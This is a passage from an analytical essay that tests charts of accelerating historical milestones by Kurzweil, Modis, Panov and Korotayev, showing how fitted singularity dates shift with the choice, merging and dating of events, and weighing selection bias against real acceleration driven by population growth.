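The five points have a slope of 0.98 and an R-squared of 0.93. They cover only 1.2 decades, so the slope could vary more than on the long charts. With gap fractions between 0.30 and 0.60, the formula 1.5 · H/L allows slopes from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. Even so, the list matches the modern ones in slope and nearly matches them in density, with 3.2 steps per decade against 2.8 for Modis.

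The blogger joked that humans were due to transcend biology around 1945, and that perhaps the atomic bomb was the singularity of the twentieth century. The 1945 date is Kurzweil's 2045 moved back a hundred years, but the line, if extended, would reach 1906.

Keeping the Modis list but moving its anchor date to 1906 leaves only three milestones in the 450 years before that date: the Renaissance 445 years earlier, the industrial revolution 131 years earlier and modern physics 6 years earlier. The blogger found six events in the same period. The extra events fill in the recent end of the chart, which is missing when the list stays fixed.

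The blogger thought that the same could be done for 1956, 1856 or 1806, and that a medieval historian could do it for 1006, but gave no lists for those years. A critic wrote the 1906 list a century later to make a point, and all six inventions on it are still famous. A chronicler living in 1906 might have chosen quite different events, which might have fitted the line better or worse.

### Historians of 1525

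The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had the same doubt about his own list of halving intervals. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he imagines historians in 1525 looking back on printing in the West (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the interval kept halving, the next events would follow after 12 years, 6 years, 3 years and so on. The intervals from 1444 onwards add up to 96 years, so history would converge in 1540.

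Counted back from 1540, the three events are 96, 48 and 24 years ago and lie exactly on a line of slope one. But three events are little evidence. Dating printing to 1450 instead would make the gaps 42 and 24 years and move the convergence to 1548.

These historians are imaginary too, but Schmidhuber draws a sound conclusion about the real ones. Kurzweil defended his chart by showing that lists from many sources give the same line. Schmidhuber points out that all those sources are contemporary and may share one bias. Fifteen lists by people who lived at the same time can show that the line does not depend on one person's taste, but not that it is independent of when those people lived.

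Schmidhuber suspects that important events, as people see them from their own time, "always seem to accelerate exponentially". He suggests that individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that double in length. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then take up about as much memory as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. The remembered events would be evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, so the plot would be a line of slope one in any century.

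He also mentions a similar rule, in which all events older than n years together receive an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. This rule would give a different chart. If the number of remembered events older than T falls as 1/T, their density (the number per year) falls as 1/T², and the line has a slope of two. The rule also leaves too few old events, since a historian following it would have to remember two billion events more than five years old to remember one more than ten billion years old. The charts of great events fit only the rule that gives equal room to each doubling.

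### Modis's answer

Modis raised the same objection to his own work. He reports that he got it into a 2012 book on the singularity over the editor's "vehement objections." Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. Modis asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the Internet was. He wrote that fewer events stand out in collective memory the further back we look, and that this alone would be enough to explain the pattern, in which case the apparent singularity would have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year.

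In 2025 Modis answered that the objection has some truth but does not invalidate his results. He argued that if a list includes only a handful of the most important milestones in 700,000 years, their importance should last. His fitted curve also depends mostly on the six milestones from the Renaissance to AI, a period too short for anything that important to be forgotten. People also usually recognise such events at once, as they did with the Internet and AI.

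This is a fair reply to the charge of forgetting, but the list for 1906 raises a different problem. Nobody has forgotten the railway, the telegraph or the telephone, yet such inventions merge into one milestone as they recede into the past. The 2025 list has no milestone between the industrial revolution, which it puts in 1769, and modern physics, in 1896. It includes the telephone and the radio in the modern physics milestone, whose date is the average of a cluster of 19 entries. Someone writing in 1906 had good reason to count several of these inventions separately, because they were recent and had changed daily life one after another.

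Modis has drawn up two lists of milestones, nearly a quarter of a century apart. The youngest milestone was five years old at the first list's anchor date and two years old when the second list appeared, as one would expect if list makers always find something great in the last few years. But Modis put nothing between the Internet and AI, which are 28 years apart on his second list, and he did not accept the suggestion to include Facebook. Two lists by one author cannot settle whether list makers generally favor recent events, but they show that an author can resist that habit.

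### Benjamin Franklin's chart

The best-known version of the argument comes from the writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), part of a book he was drafting online. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had made Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity happening in 1800. The same would have been true at the invention of radio or the appearance of the first cities, and it will still be true in a thousand years. The singularity is therefore a mirage that travels with the observer. (Franklin died in 1790, but 1775 will do just as well.)

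Kelly's reasoning assumes exponential growth, and it is correct for that case. If a quantity doubles every ten years, its curve has the same shape whatever date the chart ends on. On a chart covering a century with ordinary axes, about half of the rise comes in the last ten years, so the curve seems to shoot upwards just before the end. Thirty years later, the old peak is an eighth of the height of the new one and looks like part of the flat stretch. Kelly's essay shows this with a series of drawings by Philip Winston, who called his own post "The Singularity is Always Steep".

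But Kelly also believed, wrongly, that exponential growth makes a straight line on a log-log plot. If great events now came once every ten years and their rate had always doubled every fifty years, the gap between them would have been about four times as long a century ago and about a million times as long a thousand years ago. All of history would contain only about seven events, five of them in the last hundred years. The points would lie nearly flat on Kurzweil's axes and then turn sharply upwards.

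The line on the chart is a hyperbola, as Korotayev pointed out. A hyperbola looks different from different dates because its rate becomes infinite in one particular year. The slope is the same anywhere along the line, but the rate is not, contrary to what Kelly wrote. If the curve really ended in 2000, Franklin in 1775 would have been living at a rate of about one great event per 113 years, with no sign of it becoming infinite.

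Events that come once a century give a flat line on a log-log plot, and extending that line to the present gives a gap of one century. Kelly was therefore wrong to claim that every log-log plot points to a singularity at time zero.

Whether Franklin would have drawn the line therefore depends on which events he used. The Modis milestones would have given him the broken line from the first table, which stops long before his own day, and he would have needed new events from his own century to complete it. He might well have found them, since the blogger had no trouble finding them for 1906. But the completed line would have come from his choice of events, not from the mathematics of the curve. The same goes for the chart that Kelly predicts for the year 3006. If historians then kept today's milestones, they would see a burst of events around the year 2000, well behind them.

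Kelly has since given up part of his argument for another reason. When he republished the essay on Substack in 2026, a reader objected that it works for smooth exponentials, but that the singularity was really about whether the rules of society might suddenly reorganise, not about the rate of change. Kelly agreed that he had mixed up the two ideas, and said that such a transition could come any day. This doesn't affect the argument about the chart, which measures only a rate.

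### Extending the line to last month

A chart of the gaps between events must stop one event early, because the last event has no later event to measure a gap to. This is a simpler explanation for why Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years ago, which Kevin Drum called cheating in his Washington Monthly post. *Countdown to Singularity (Log and Linear)*, by the GitHub user inspired12, lists the dates behind the chart. The last point is the personal computer, 27 years ago, with a gap of 14 years to the World Wide Web. The Web is the last event on the list, so it gets no point.

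Drum extended the line and read off one invention a week, but that rate reflects where he stopped more than the pace of invention in 2005. On Kurzweil's list the typical gap is 0.58 of the time before present. The gap is therefore about 16 years at 27 years before present, two and a half weeks at one month, one week at twelve days, and 14 hours at one day. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so a reader can always extend the line further and get a shorter gap.

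Extending the line to one month before present calls for only about six events after the Web, not fifty inventions in a year. Kurzweil's list has about 2.6 steps for each factor of ten in time before present, and there are 2.2 factors of ten between the Web, 13 years before present, and one month before present. At the list's average spacing, the six events would have come roughly 5.4, 2.2 and 0.9 years before the summer of 2005, and then 4.5 months, eight weeks and three weeks before it.

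Kurzweil gave Kelly the same answer that he had emailed to Drum. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He adds that even on an ordinary time axis, a forecaster can extend a trend only if nothing is about to stop it.

Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects differ from one stretch to another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one changed the world. Kurzweil also said that by "singularity" he means something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, rather than a point of infinite growth.

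These replies concede a lot. If the line cannot be extended, the chart called "Countdown to Singularity" does not count down to anything, because its zero is the year the author was writing. Technology Liberation Front thought Kurzweil was partly right about the extension, but thought the title still suggests that the present is special. And if what matters is the level a technology has reached, the evidence has to come from measurements the chart does not contain, such as the number of nodes.

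These events also fail Kurzweil's own rule for valid forecasts, which requires a straight line when the gaps are plotted on a logarithmic axis against an ordinary time axis. The points form a curve in the version he printed on these axes. By his dates, the gap halved about every 183 years between printing and the industrial revolution, every 173 from then to the telephone, every 84 between the telephone and the computer, and every 26 between the computer and the personal computer. A forecast would depend on which of these rates the forecaster carried forward.

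What Kurzweil keeps is the claim that great events have come faster and faster. This claim does not need the log-log plot or any anchor date, because the gaps in years are the same from wherever one counts. They do depend on who chose the events. The list for 1906 and Kurzweil's list can be joined at the radio, if we count Kurzweil's dates back from 2004:

| From | To | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|
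| Printing press, 1456 | Steam engine, 1706 | 250 |
| Steam engine, 1706 | Railroad, 1806 | 100 |
| Railroad, 1806 | Telegraph, 1836 | 30 |
| Telegraph, 1836 | Telephone, 1876 | 40 |
| Telephone, 1876 | Radio, 1894 | 18 |
| Radio, 1894 | Computer, 1939 | 45 |
| Computer, 1939 | Personal computer, 1977 | 38 |
| Personal computer, 1977 | World Wide Web, 1991 | 14 |

The six gaps since 1806 average 31 years and show no clear trend. Kurzweil's list accelerates steadily over the same period because it counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one event and leaves out the railway and the telegraph. The joined list combines two authors' judgements and is no more objective than either part. It still shows a sharp acceleration before 1806, with gaps shrinking from 250 years to 30, and that part of Kurzweil's claim does not depend on whether one writes in 1906 or 2004.

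## Removing, merging and re-dating events, and what happens to the predicted date

Moving the anchor date hardly changes the line, so the line can't be used to identify the right year to count from. A fit can still treat that year as an unknown and find the value that makes the points straightest. Korotayev did this to get a singularity date (t*), which looks like a forecast but moves by decades with small, defensible changes to the list of events.

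### How to fit the date

The search tests candidate years one at a time, such as 2020, 2021 and 2022. For each candidate, it counts the years x from each event to that year, plots the rate of events against x on two logarithmic axes, draws the least-squares line and adds up the squared vertical distances of the points from it. It then keeps the year with the smallest sum.

A wrong end year bends the recent part of the line. Suppose the events in the halving list fall 1,024, 512, 256 and so on down to 1 year before the end, and the end is placed 30 years too late. The oldest event moves from x = 1,024 to x = 1,054, a barely visible shift. The event 2 years before the true end moves to x = 32, where its gap would have to be about 16 years to stay on the line, but it is still one year.

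The same shift of 30 years adds 30 per cent to x for an event a century old and 0.003 per cent for one a million years old. If each decade (factor of ten) on the axis is one centimetre long, the younger event's point moves by about a millimetre and the older one's by about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Moving t* one year later shifts any point by 0.43/x decades, so at the best-fitting year the points' signed distances from the line, each divided by x, must add up to zero. With t* near 2030, the four newest points on the Modis list have about 95 per cent of the weight in this sum. The other 22, from the Milky Way to the invention of zero, help to fix the height and slope of the line but have almost no direct effect on the year.

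The predicted date is a compromise between fitting two points. Counted from 2000, the gap after the transistor milestone is 0.90 of the time between that milestone and 2000, which is too high for the line. Counting from 2031 lowers this fraction to 0.56, but it also lowers the fraction for modern physics from 0.50 to 0.38, which is too low.

Repeating the search on the 26 Modis points gives 2031, close to the 2029 that Korotayev found. The fit is almost as good for other years:

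| Candidate year | Slope | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.99 | 0.9986 |
| 2031 | 1.00 | 0.9989 |
| 2060 | 1.01 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 1.02 | 0.9984 |

If the scatter around the line were independent from point to point, a standard 95 per cent range for t* would run from about 2002 to about 2074.

### Four dates from two lists

Korotayev's two dates, 2029 for the Modis list and 2027 for Panov's, come from this kind of search. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto fitted the same two lists and got 2058 ± 18 and 2016 ± 3.

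They used ordinary axes and a straight line for the gap against time before the present, and they forced the line through the newest point. Only the slope, β, was left to fit. On such a line the gap shrinks to zero g/β years after the newest plotted event, where g is the gap that follows that event. For the Modis list this is 45/0.513, or 88 years, and for the Panov list 40/0.608, or 66 years. (The stated error in β would move the first date by little more than a year, so it does not explain the ± 18.)

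The paper then adds the 88 years to the wrong year. It gives the Modis dates as years before 2020 but leaves the numbers unchanged, although Modis counted from 2000. This puts the milestone of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor in 1970 and the Internet in 2015. The paper converts Panov's dates correctly, giving the information revolution of 1950 as 70 years before 2020.

The slip does not change the line, because the gaps and the distances between events stay the same. But every calendar year taken from the line is 20 years too late, so the Modis date should be 2038. If the 20 years are instead added to each event's age, the slope on logarithmic axes goes from 0.994 to 1.001, a change too small to see on the chart. The corrected date is nine years from Korotayev's, and the two lists are now 22 years apart instead of 42.

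Bellina and colleagues themselves warn that the date is arbitrary and "strongly depends on the chosen endpoint". With the same β, a line forced through the modern physics milestone reaches zero in 1997, one through the industrial revolution in 2019, and one through the Renaissance in 2073.

They also argue that the singularity results from treating time as continuous, and that a model which moves one event at a time passes it. Their stepwise model puts the next milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of them after the supposed singularity. Counted from 2000, these dates become 2025 and 2045, and the first is two years from the date Modis later gave to artificial intelligence. But each step in this model multiplies the gap by 1/(1 + β), or 0.66, and gaps that shrink by a fixed ratio have a finite sum. All the future milestones would therefore arrive before about 2083, or 2103 on the paper's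 own count, so the model delays the singularity but does not remove it.

### Where the list ends

The Internet is the newest event on the list, and its place there is the least settled. Removing it leaves the transistor milestone with no successor, so that milestone can no longer be plotted, and the predicted date t* falls from 2031 to 2005. The next table shows the effect of removing or adding other events. Its last row adds AI, which Modis dates to 2023, to the old list.

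| Newest event on the list | Points | t* | Years from the newest event to t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution, 1775 | 23 | 2131 | 356 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 24 | 2044 | 144 |
| DNA, transistor, 1950 | 25 | 2005 | 55 |
| Internet, 1995 | 26 | 2031 | 36 |
| AI, 2023 | 27 | 2048 | 25 |

The slope stays within 0.01 of one in every row. The predicted date gets earlier and then later, and each of the last two additions moved it later. The range around each date is wide enough that a single fixed year near 2040 is still possible, but the list isn't enough to determine which year.

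Removing the last event from Panov's list moves t* the other way, from about 2028 to about 2060. That event is the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, which Korotayev does not plot but needs for the gap after 1950. Korotayev was impressed that two independent lists gave dates only two years apart, but the dates are 55 years apart when the last event is removed from each list.

Heinz von Foerster, who with two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960, had already noticed this behaviour. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, he calculated that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead.

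Modis's forecasts also depend on the newest gap, although he fits a logistic curve, which has no singularity. His earlier fit predicted the next milestone in about 2033. When he decided that AI had arrived in 2023, the gap between the Internet and the next milestone became 28 years instead of 38, which raised the complexity assigned to the Internet. His refitted curve predicts the milestone after AI in 2050–2052. A hyperbola fitted to the same 14 milestones becomes infinite in about 2057.

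### Splitting and merging

List makers must also decide what counts as one event. Technology Liberation Front was right that splitting Kurzweil's "telephone, electricity, radio" entry into separate events 15 years apart means the points no longer form a straight line.

On Kurzweil's list the combined entry is 130 years before 2004 and the computer is 65 years before it, so the gap is 65 years. Splitting the combined entry into three, at 130, 115 and 100 years, would give gaps of 15, 15 and 35 years. The typical gap on this list is 0.58 of the time before present, which for these three entries is 75, 67 and 58 years. The first two points would fall below the line by factors of about 5 and 4.5. At one centimetre per factor of ten, that is about seven millimetres, which a reader would notice even though the chart makes deviations look small.

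The Modis list has a similar cluster in its modern physics milestone. Replacing that milestone with three, in 1885, 1900 and 1915, gives a fitted line with a slope of 1.02 and an R-squared of 0.996. Both values are almost unchanged, but t* falls to 1997, only two years after the last event.

Merging has the opposite effect here. Someone could reasonably regard the transistor and the Internet as two stages of one information revolution and date it to 1970. That change moves the predicted date, t*, from 2031 to 2043.

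Both edits are plausible, because Modis's own milestones are clusters, and a different bucket width would have divided some of them differently. But people disagree most about the four or five newest clusters, which determine the predicted year.

### Adding an event between every pair

In *Scale relativity and fractal space-time*, the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale, who worked with Chaline on the dates of evolutionary leaps, considers what happens if a list maker doubles the number of events by lowering the bar for importance. The fixed ratio k between successive intervals in Nottale and Chaline's formula changes to its square root, but the critical date stays the same.

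In the halving list, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between 1,024 and 512 years before the end is 724, and between 512 and 256 it is 362. Adding events at these midpoints splits each step by a factor of 2 into two steps by a factor of 1.41. The gap fraction drops from 0.50 to 0.29, which lowers every point by the same 0.23 decades, so the slope is still one and the predicted end date does not change.

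This is why we can learn little about nature from k, or from Panov's coefficient of 2.67. Nottale accepts this, writing that only the largest value, for the very greatest events, could have a meaning. But he expects the critical date to be a real property of each lineage, and he reports that fossil lists drawn up with different thresholds gave the same date within the margin of error.

In the formula, inserting an event at the geometric midpoint between two others leaves the predicted date unchanged, as algebra shows. In real lists, this holds only if the midpoint was calculated using the predicted date as the end of the timeline, because the midpoint depends on the end. The midpoint between 1950 and 1995 is 1984 if the timeline ends in 2000, and 1977 if it ends in 2031.

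Removing every second event from the Modis list is a fairer check, since it involves no invented dates. The 14 odd-numbered milestones, which include the newest event, the Internet, give a t* of 2027, close to the date from the full list. The 13 even-numbered ones, which end with the transistor, give 2004. In both halves the slope stays at one and the typical gap fraction rises from a little over one half to nearly 0.8, as the square-root rule predicts.

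### Old dates and new dates

Errors in the dates follow the same pattern. Modis dates the first multicellular life to a billion years ago. Moving it to 600 million years ago tilts the whole line slightly, which changes t* by only about one year.

The last milestone on the same list, "Internet, human genome sequenced", is dated 1995, but the first draft sequences of the human genome were published in 2001. Changing the milestone's date to 2001 moves t* from 2031 to 2039.

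Modis has in effect tested re-dating himself. His 2025 article draws on 128 dates, including 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. It gives two versions of the 14 milestones, one averaged from all 128 dates and one from the 56 he considers major. The wheel and writing are 4,649 years before 2000 in one version and 5,450 in the other. The industrial revolution is 231 years before 2000 in one and 200 in the other. Yet the fitted singularity dates are about 2058 and 2057, because the Internet and AI have the same dates in both versions and the transistor milestone differs by only two years.

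So how well we know the dates of early life is no reason to trust or dismiss the predicted date, t*.

### Fitted dates as evidence

Several of these dates have already passed. Korotayev's survey of earlier attempts begins with the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko found 1981, and Panov calculated 2004. Grinchenko interpreted the time after his date as a slowdown, and Panov soon began studying a slowdown in science and technology. This interpretation is hard to refute, because people can always call a fitted date that passes without an explosion the turning point.

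Von Foerster's date for world population, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed too, long after population growth fell behind the hyperbola. Korotayev, who did not expect an explosion of technology around 2029 either, warned in 2018 against taking the agreement between von Foerster's year and Panov's too seriously, because it involved a lot of coincidence.

Nottale's group applied a related law to the yearly minimum of Arctic sea ice. Their fit had a critical date of 2012 and implied an ice-free ocean by September 2011. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* reports a correction to 2014–2015 after newer data became available. The Arctic still had more than three million square kilometres of ice at its lowest point in 2012, and more than four million in 2015. A curve of this type can fit past data closely and still miss the date, because the predicted date depends so heavily on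 the most recent data.

Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev nevertheless use the fitted dates to support a forecast. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), they put the probability of artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, by 2027–2029 close to one because, according to the abstract, these years "surprisingly coincide" with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. This argument gives Korotayev's two dates far more weight than he gave them in 2018.

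The two lists are not evidence that human-level AI will arrive in those years, though it may well do so. Their newest events are from 1991 and 1995, and neither list has an entry for AI. The agreement between the lists also depends on those two events. Without them, the same method would give 2060 for Panov's list and 2005 for Modis's.

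## Whether real acceleration could produce the same line, and how to tell

Great events could have sped up even if every fitted singularity date were worthless. A list of dates cannot show whether they did, because the number of events on it depends both on what happened and on what the list maker chose to include.

### One list and two unknowns

Let λ(T) be the true rate of great events T years ago, and p(T) the chance that an event of that age gets onto a list. The number of listed events per year is then

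D(T) = λ(T) · p(T).

The dates on the list reveal only D. The Modis list has 27 milestones over 21.4 factors of e, so D(T) is about 1.25/T. That is one listed event per 800 years around a thousand years ago, and one per 800,000 years around a million years ago. Any rate and any chance that multiply to 1.25/T will produce dates of this kind. Here are four such histories, in all of which the list maker includes every event from five years ago:

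| True history | Events a million years ago | Chance that one is listed | Events in ten billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up as 1/T | one per 800,000 years | 1 | 27 |
| Speeds up as 1/√T | one per 1,800 years | 1 in 450 | 112,000 |
| Steady | one every 4 years | 1 in 200,000 | 2.5 billion |
| Slows down as √T | 110 per year | 1 in 90 million | 75 trillion |

All four cases give about 27 entries and a line of slope one. If the true rate of events varies as 1/T^u and an event's chance of being listed varies as 1/T^s, the slope is u + s. A slope of one therefore shows that u and s add up to one, but not how much of the slope comes from a change in the true rate and how much from the list maker's selection.

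The chance of being listed also need not be a fixed function of age. A list maker who spaces events evenly on a logarithmic time scale picks about three from each factor of ten in age, whether that period contains three candidates or three million. The chance of being listed is then p(T) = 1.25/(T · λ(T)), which depends on the true rate λ(T), and the listed dates follow the same pattern for any history with enough candidates. Since a chance cannot exceed 1, the list still implies that the true rate was at least 1.25/T.

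The true rate is also undefined until someone decides how important an event must be to count. The blog post *Birthdays and the nature of historical time* describes how this threshold shifts in lists of famous people's birthdays. Leonardo da Vinci and Johann Sebastian Bach are on them, but many people who were well known in their times are not, while someone born recently needs far less fame to be included. A threshold that rises with age can produce the 1/T rule exactly. If events ten times as important are ten times as rare, and the threshold rises in proportion to age, then an event from 1,000 years ago has a tenth of the chance of being listed that one from 100 years ago has.

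A good argument for real acceleration is that a steady history would require too many missing events. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* makes this argument about fossils. The interval between major leaps fell from about a billion years at the beginning of life to about a million now, and the number of missing leaps needed to make the intervals even seems unreasonably large. One leap per million years since life began would make about 4,000 in all, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them left no trace if they were as important as the first complex cells.

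A fixed standard of importance must apply to recent events as well as old ones. Trubitsyn (2023), in *Критика обоснования ускорения истории при помощи синергетики и концепции «Большой истории»*, a philosopher's critique of such models, asks whether the beginning of the Middle Ages, the computer and the end of the Cold War belong on the same list as the origin of life. If an event must be as important as the appearance of complex cells, most of the recent entries may drop out. If the end of the Cold War is important enough, the list should also include every Cambrian event of equal importance, and nobody knows how many there were. The acceleration is therefore well defined only if we can compare the importance of a new body plan with that of a new political order.

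### Perceiving ratios

The best-known psychological account of such a shifting standard is the Weber–Fechner law, a name for two nineteenth-century laws. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed fraction of the amount they are comparing. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 105, they will need 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. Under Fechner's law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

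If a list maker judges dates this way, the step from 10,000 to 5,000 years ago feels as long as the step from 100 to 50. Events that seem evenly spaced then have a constant ratio between their ages, which gives a slope of one.

The slope is one only if the felt distance of an event grows as the logarithm of its age. If felt distance instead grows as a power of age, T^b, equal felt steps correspond to gaps proportional to T^(1−b), and the slope is 1 − b. When b is one half, the dates are the squares from the earlier table of spacings, and the slope is one half. Vladik Kreinovich, of the University of Texas at El Paso, reports that a power law describes people's subjective sense of time reasonably well, and a logarithm even better. This supports the perceptual explanation only by analogy, because nobody has a felt sense of a billion years, and people know such dates as numbers from books.

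Perception also does not explain why the steps are so large. Anyone can tell 4,907 years ago from 2,437, so the Modis milestones are much further apart than the smallest noticeable difference. The law can explain why the steps grow with age, but their size depends on how many entries the list maker wants.

Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a series with a hyperbolic shape, but holds that the Modis and Panov series are explained "first of all" by real hyperbolic acceleration. This wording allows for some effect of perception.

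Two accounts of the book containing this chapter support the chapter's conclusion but give little argument for it. Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, says the chapter clearly shows that the pattern is real. The book's editors, Korotayev and LePoire, mention in *The Singularity in Big History* that human perception casts doubt on the trend, and answer that the trend helps people understand long time scales. But a logarithmic timeline would help just as much if its events had been chosen to fit the trend.

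Korotayev makes his stronger arguments in other work. Two people using different sources arrived at the same curve, and world population followed a similar one.

### Two lists from the same present

Korotayev compared the sources of the two lists and found none in common. Modis used Western works in English. Panov cited 18 Russian works, nine Western books in Russian translation and three works in English. If one man's taste or one textbook had produced the line, the other list should have looked different.

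Korotayev compares the entries side by side only for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where few of them match. For the period since agriculture, they match closely:

| Panov | Modis |
|---|---|
| Neolithic revolution, 12,000–9,000 years ago | Agriculture, 11,000 years ago |
| Cities, states, writing, 4000–3000 BC | Wheel, writing, early empires, about 2900 BC |
| Iron Age, Socrates, Buddha, 800–500 BC | Democracy, city-states, Buddha, about 440 BC |
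| Fall of Rome, Christianity, Islam, 400–630 | Fall of Rome, Muslim conquest, decimals, 560 |
| Printing, start of the modern period, 1450–1550 | Printing, Renaissance, 1461 |
| Steam and electricity, 1830–1840 | Steam engine, industrial revolution, 1775 |
| no entry | Modern physics, electricity, cars, 1900 |
| Information revolution, 1950 | Transistor, DNA, nuclear energy, 1950 |
| End of the Communist bloc, global information, 1991 | Internet, 1995 |

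So the lists are least independent at the recent end, which almost entirely determines the fitted date. Two people may both name printing because it really mattered. But Trubitsyn points out that the fall of the Western Roman Empire hardly affected even China, let alone the Americas, and that the Eastern Empire lasted for centuries more. The fall's place on both lists reflects the European division of history into ancient, medieval and modern, which historians learn in both Moscow and Geneva.

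Both men also drew up their lists around 2000, so their lists, like the fifteen on Kurzweil's chart, may share a bias towards their own time. Trubitsyn calls this bias "chronocentrism" and concludes that the neat hyperbola comes mainly from an arbitrary choice of dates. His explanation, like de Vries's, is plausible but untested. Panov admitted that his method of choosing revolutions was somewhat ambiguous, because he had no definition of a new phase of evolution that was independent of expert opinion.

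Korotayev was also impressed that the constants in the two formulas are similar, 2.1 for Modis and 1.9 for Panov. The constant depends only on how many events each man listed per factor of ten in time before the present, so any two lists of about the same length over the same span would have similar constants.

More contributors do not necessarily make a list more independent. For his 2025 list, Modis emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions after seeing the list.

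Modis says in the same article that most of the data sets behind his earlier work did not extend into the twentieth century. Most of the people whose lists he merged were therefore not adding recent events to please the reader, as De Vries's list maker does. But this also means that only a few contributors, including Modis, supplied the most recent milestones.

### World population as a witness

Population is a better witness because nobody has to choose which events matter. The 1960 formula of von Foerster and his colleagues, with rounded numbers, is

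population = 215,000 million / (2027 − t),

where t is the year. The exponent in the original formula is 0.99, close to those Korotayev found for the two lists. On the lists, only the rate of new milestones follows a hyperbola, not their number. Korotayev accepts this difference and argues that the rate of events should be proportional to the number of people.

Korotayev (2020), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, takes this reasoning from the economist Michael Kremer. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. Inventions let the Earth feed more people, who invent more. This feedback makes population grow hyperbolically, and great inventions should become more frequent in step with it.

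Korotayev (2020) plots Panov's rate of events against Kremer's population figures in *О взаимосвязи между формулой увеличения планетарной сложности и уравнением гиперболического роста численности*, an article on the link between the formula for increasing planetary complexity and the equation for hyperbolic population growth. The correlation is 0.997, or 0.992 with a list of technological transitions by Leonid Grinin and colleagues.

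Korotayev thought that even the people who proposed the theory would be surprised by such strong support. But any two quantities that rise as one over the time left before roughly the same year will be highly correlated. Suppose we pick ten arbitrary dates, starting 25,600 years before 2000 and halving the distance each time until 50 years before 2000. The rate of events is then 2/T, where T is the number of years before 2000. The correlation between this rate and the population that von Foerster's formula gives for the same ten years is 0.99.

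A few recent points also dominate the correlation. If population is calculated from the formula, its correlation with the rate of events is 0.999 across Panov's eight revolutions since 40,000 years ago, but about three quarters of the covariance comes from the single point for 1950. Population and the rate were both far higher then than at any of the earlier dates, so the other seven points could lie almost anywhere near the bottom left corner of the chart without changing the correlation much.

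Korotayev also relies on Alexey Fomin's finding that world population grew by a factor of about 2.8 on average from one of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor (2.67 by Panov's own figure). This match doesn't by itself link the events to population, because a population that follows a hyperbola multiplies by the same ratio from each date to the next on any list with a constant ratio between dates, whatever happened on those dates. For example, it roughly doubles from each of the ten halving dates to the next.

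Grinin's list has almost twice as many transitions since the agricultural revolution as Panov's, yet its correlation with population is almost as high. If the number of people determined how many great events occur, the two lists could not both be complete, but the correlation does not help to choose between them.

The early population figures are also uncertain. The physicist Sergey Kapitsa had proposed that each period of history contains about the same number of human lives, nine or ten billion. Trubitsyn objects that researchers mostly calculated the early numbers with mathematical models, so it is no surprise that they make a neat graph. Nobody can say whether six, nine or twelve billion people lived in a given prehistoric period. Kononov goes further in *Мистика и истина гиперболического закона*, arguing that the classic results for hyperbolic growth rest almost entirely on estimates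 for 1650–1970. In other periods, he says, population followed other laws, and growth alternated with stagnation.

Even so, the population argument shows that a real process could produce the line, through a simple mechanism that should make inventions speed up. The correlation adds little support, because log-uniform dates unrelated to population would pass the same test.

### Population for the recent part, selection for the rest

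Population growth cannot explain the milestones before humans. In *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, de Vries suggested that it could still be the main cause of the acceleration in historical times, with some effect of selection, while the list makers' habits explain the earlier milestones. He called this a hunch, had not tested it, and thought the data might be too sparse and arbitrary to make a test worthwhile.

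The formula for listed events shows why real acceleration is hard to test for. If the true rate rises as 1/T because of population, and the chance of being listed also varies as 1/T, then the density of listed events varies as 1/T² and the slope is two. The Modis milestones since agriculture have a slope of 0.94, but this doesn't rule out both causes acting at full strength, because a list with a slope of two would have to be much longer. Starting from the gap of about 6,000 years after agriculture, it would need about 400 events to reach fifty years ago, and Modis has nine. Someone with room for nine has to raise the threshold for inclusion until only nine are left, which returns the slope to about one, however fast history really moved.

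The compromise also has trouble explaining why the line does not bend where humans enter. The Modis list has 3.0 steps per decade from the Milky Way to the first stone tools, and 2.7 from there to the Internet. If biological evolution set the pace in the earlier part and the number of inventors set it in the later part, there is no obvious reason for the two rates to match. They would match automatically if the list maker spread events evenly, or if a single law covered life and human history, as Korotayev believes. Harper reports that Sergey Malkov, a contributor to Korotayev's book, argues that biological and social evolution share a way of growing but not a singularity. In that case, the single line on the chart would need another explanation.

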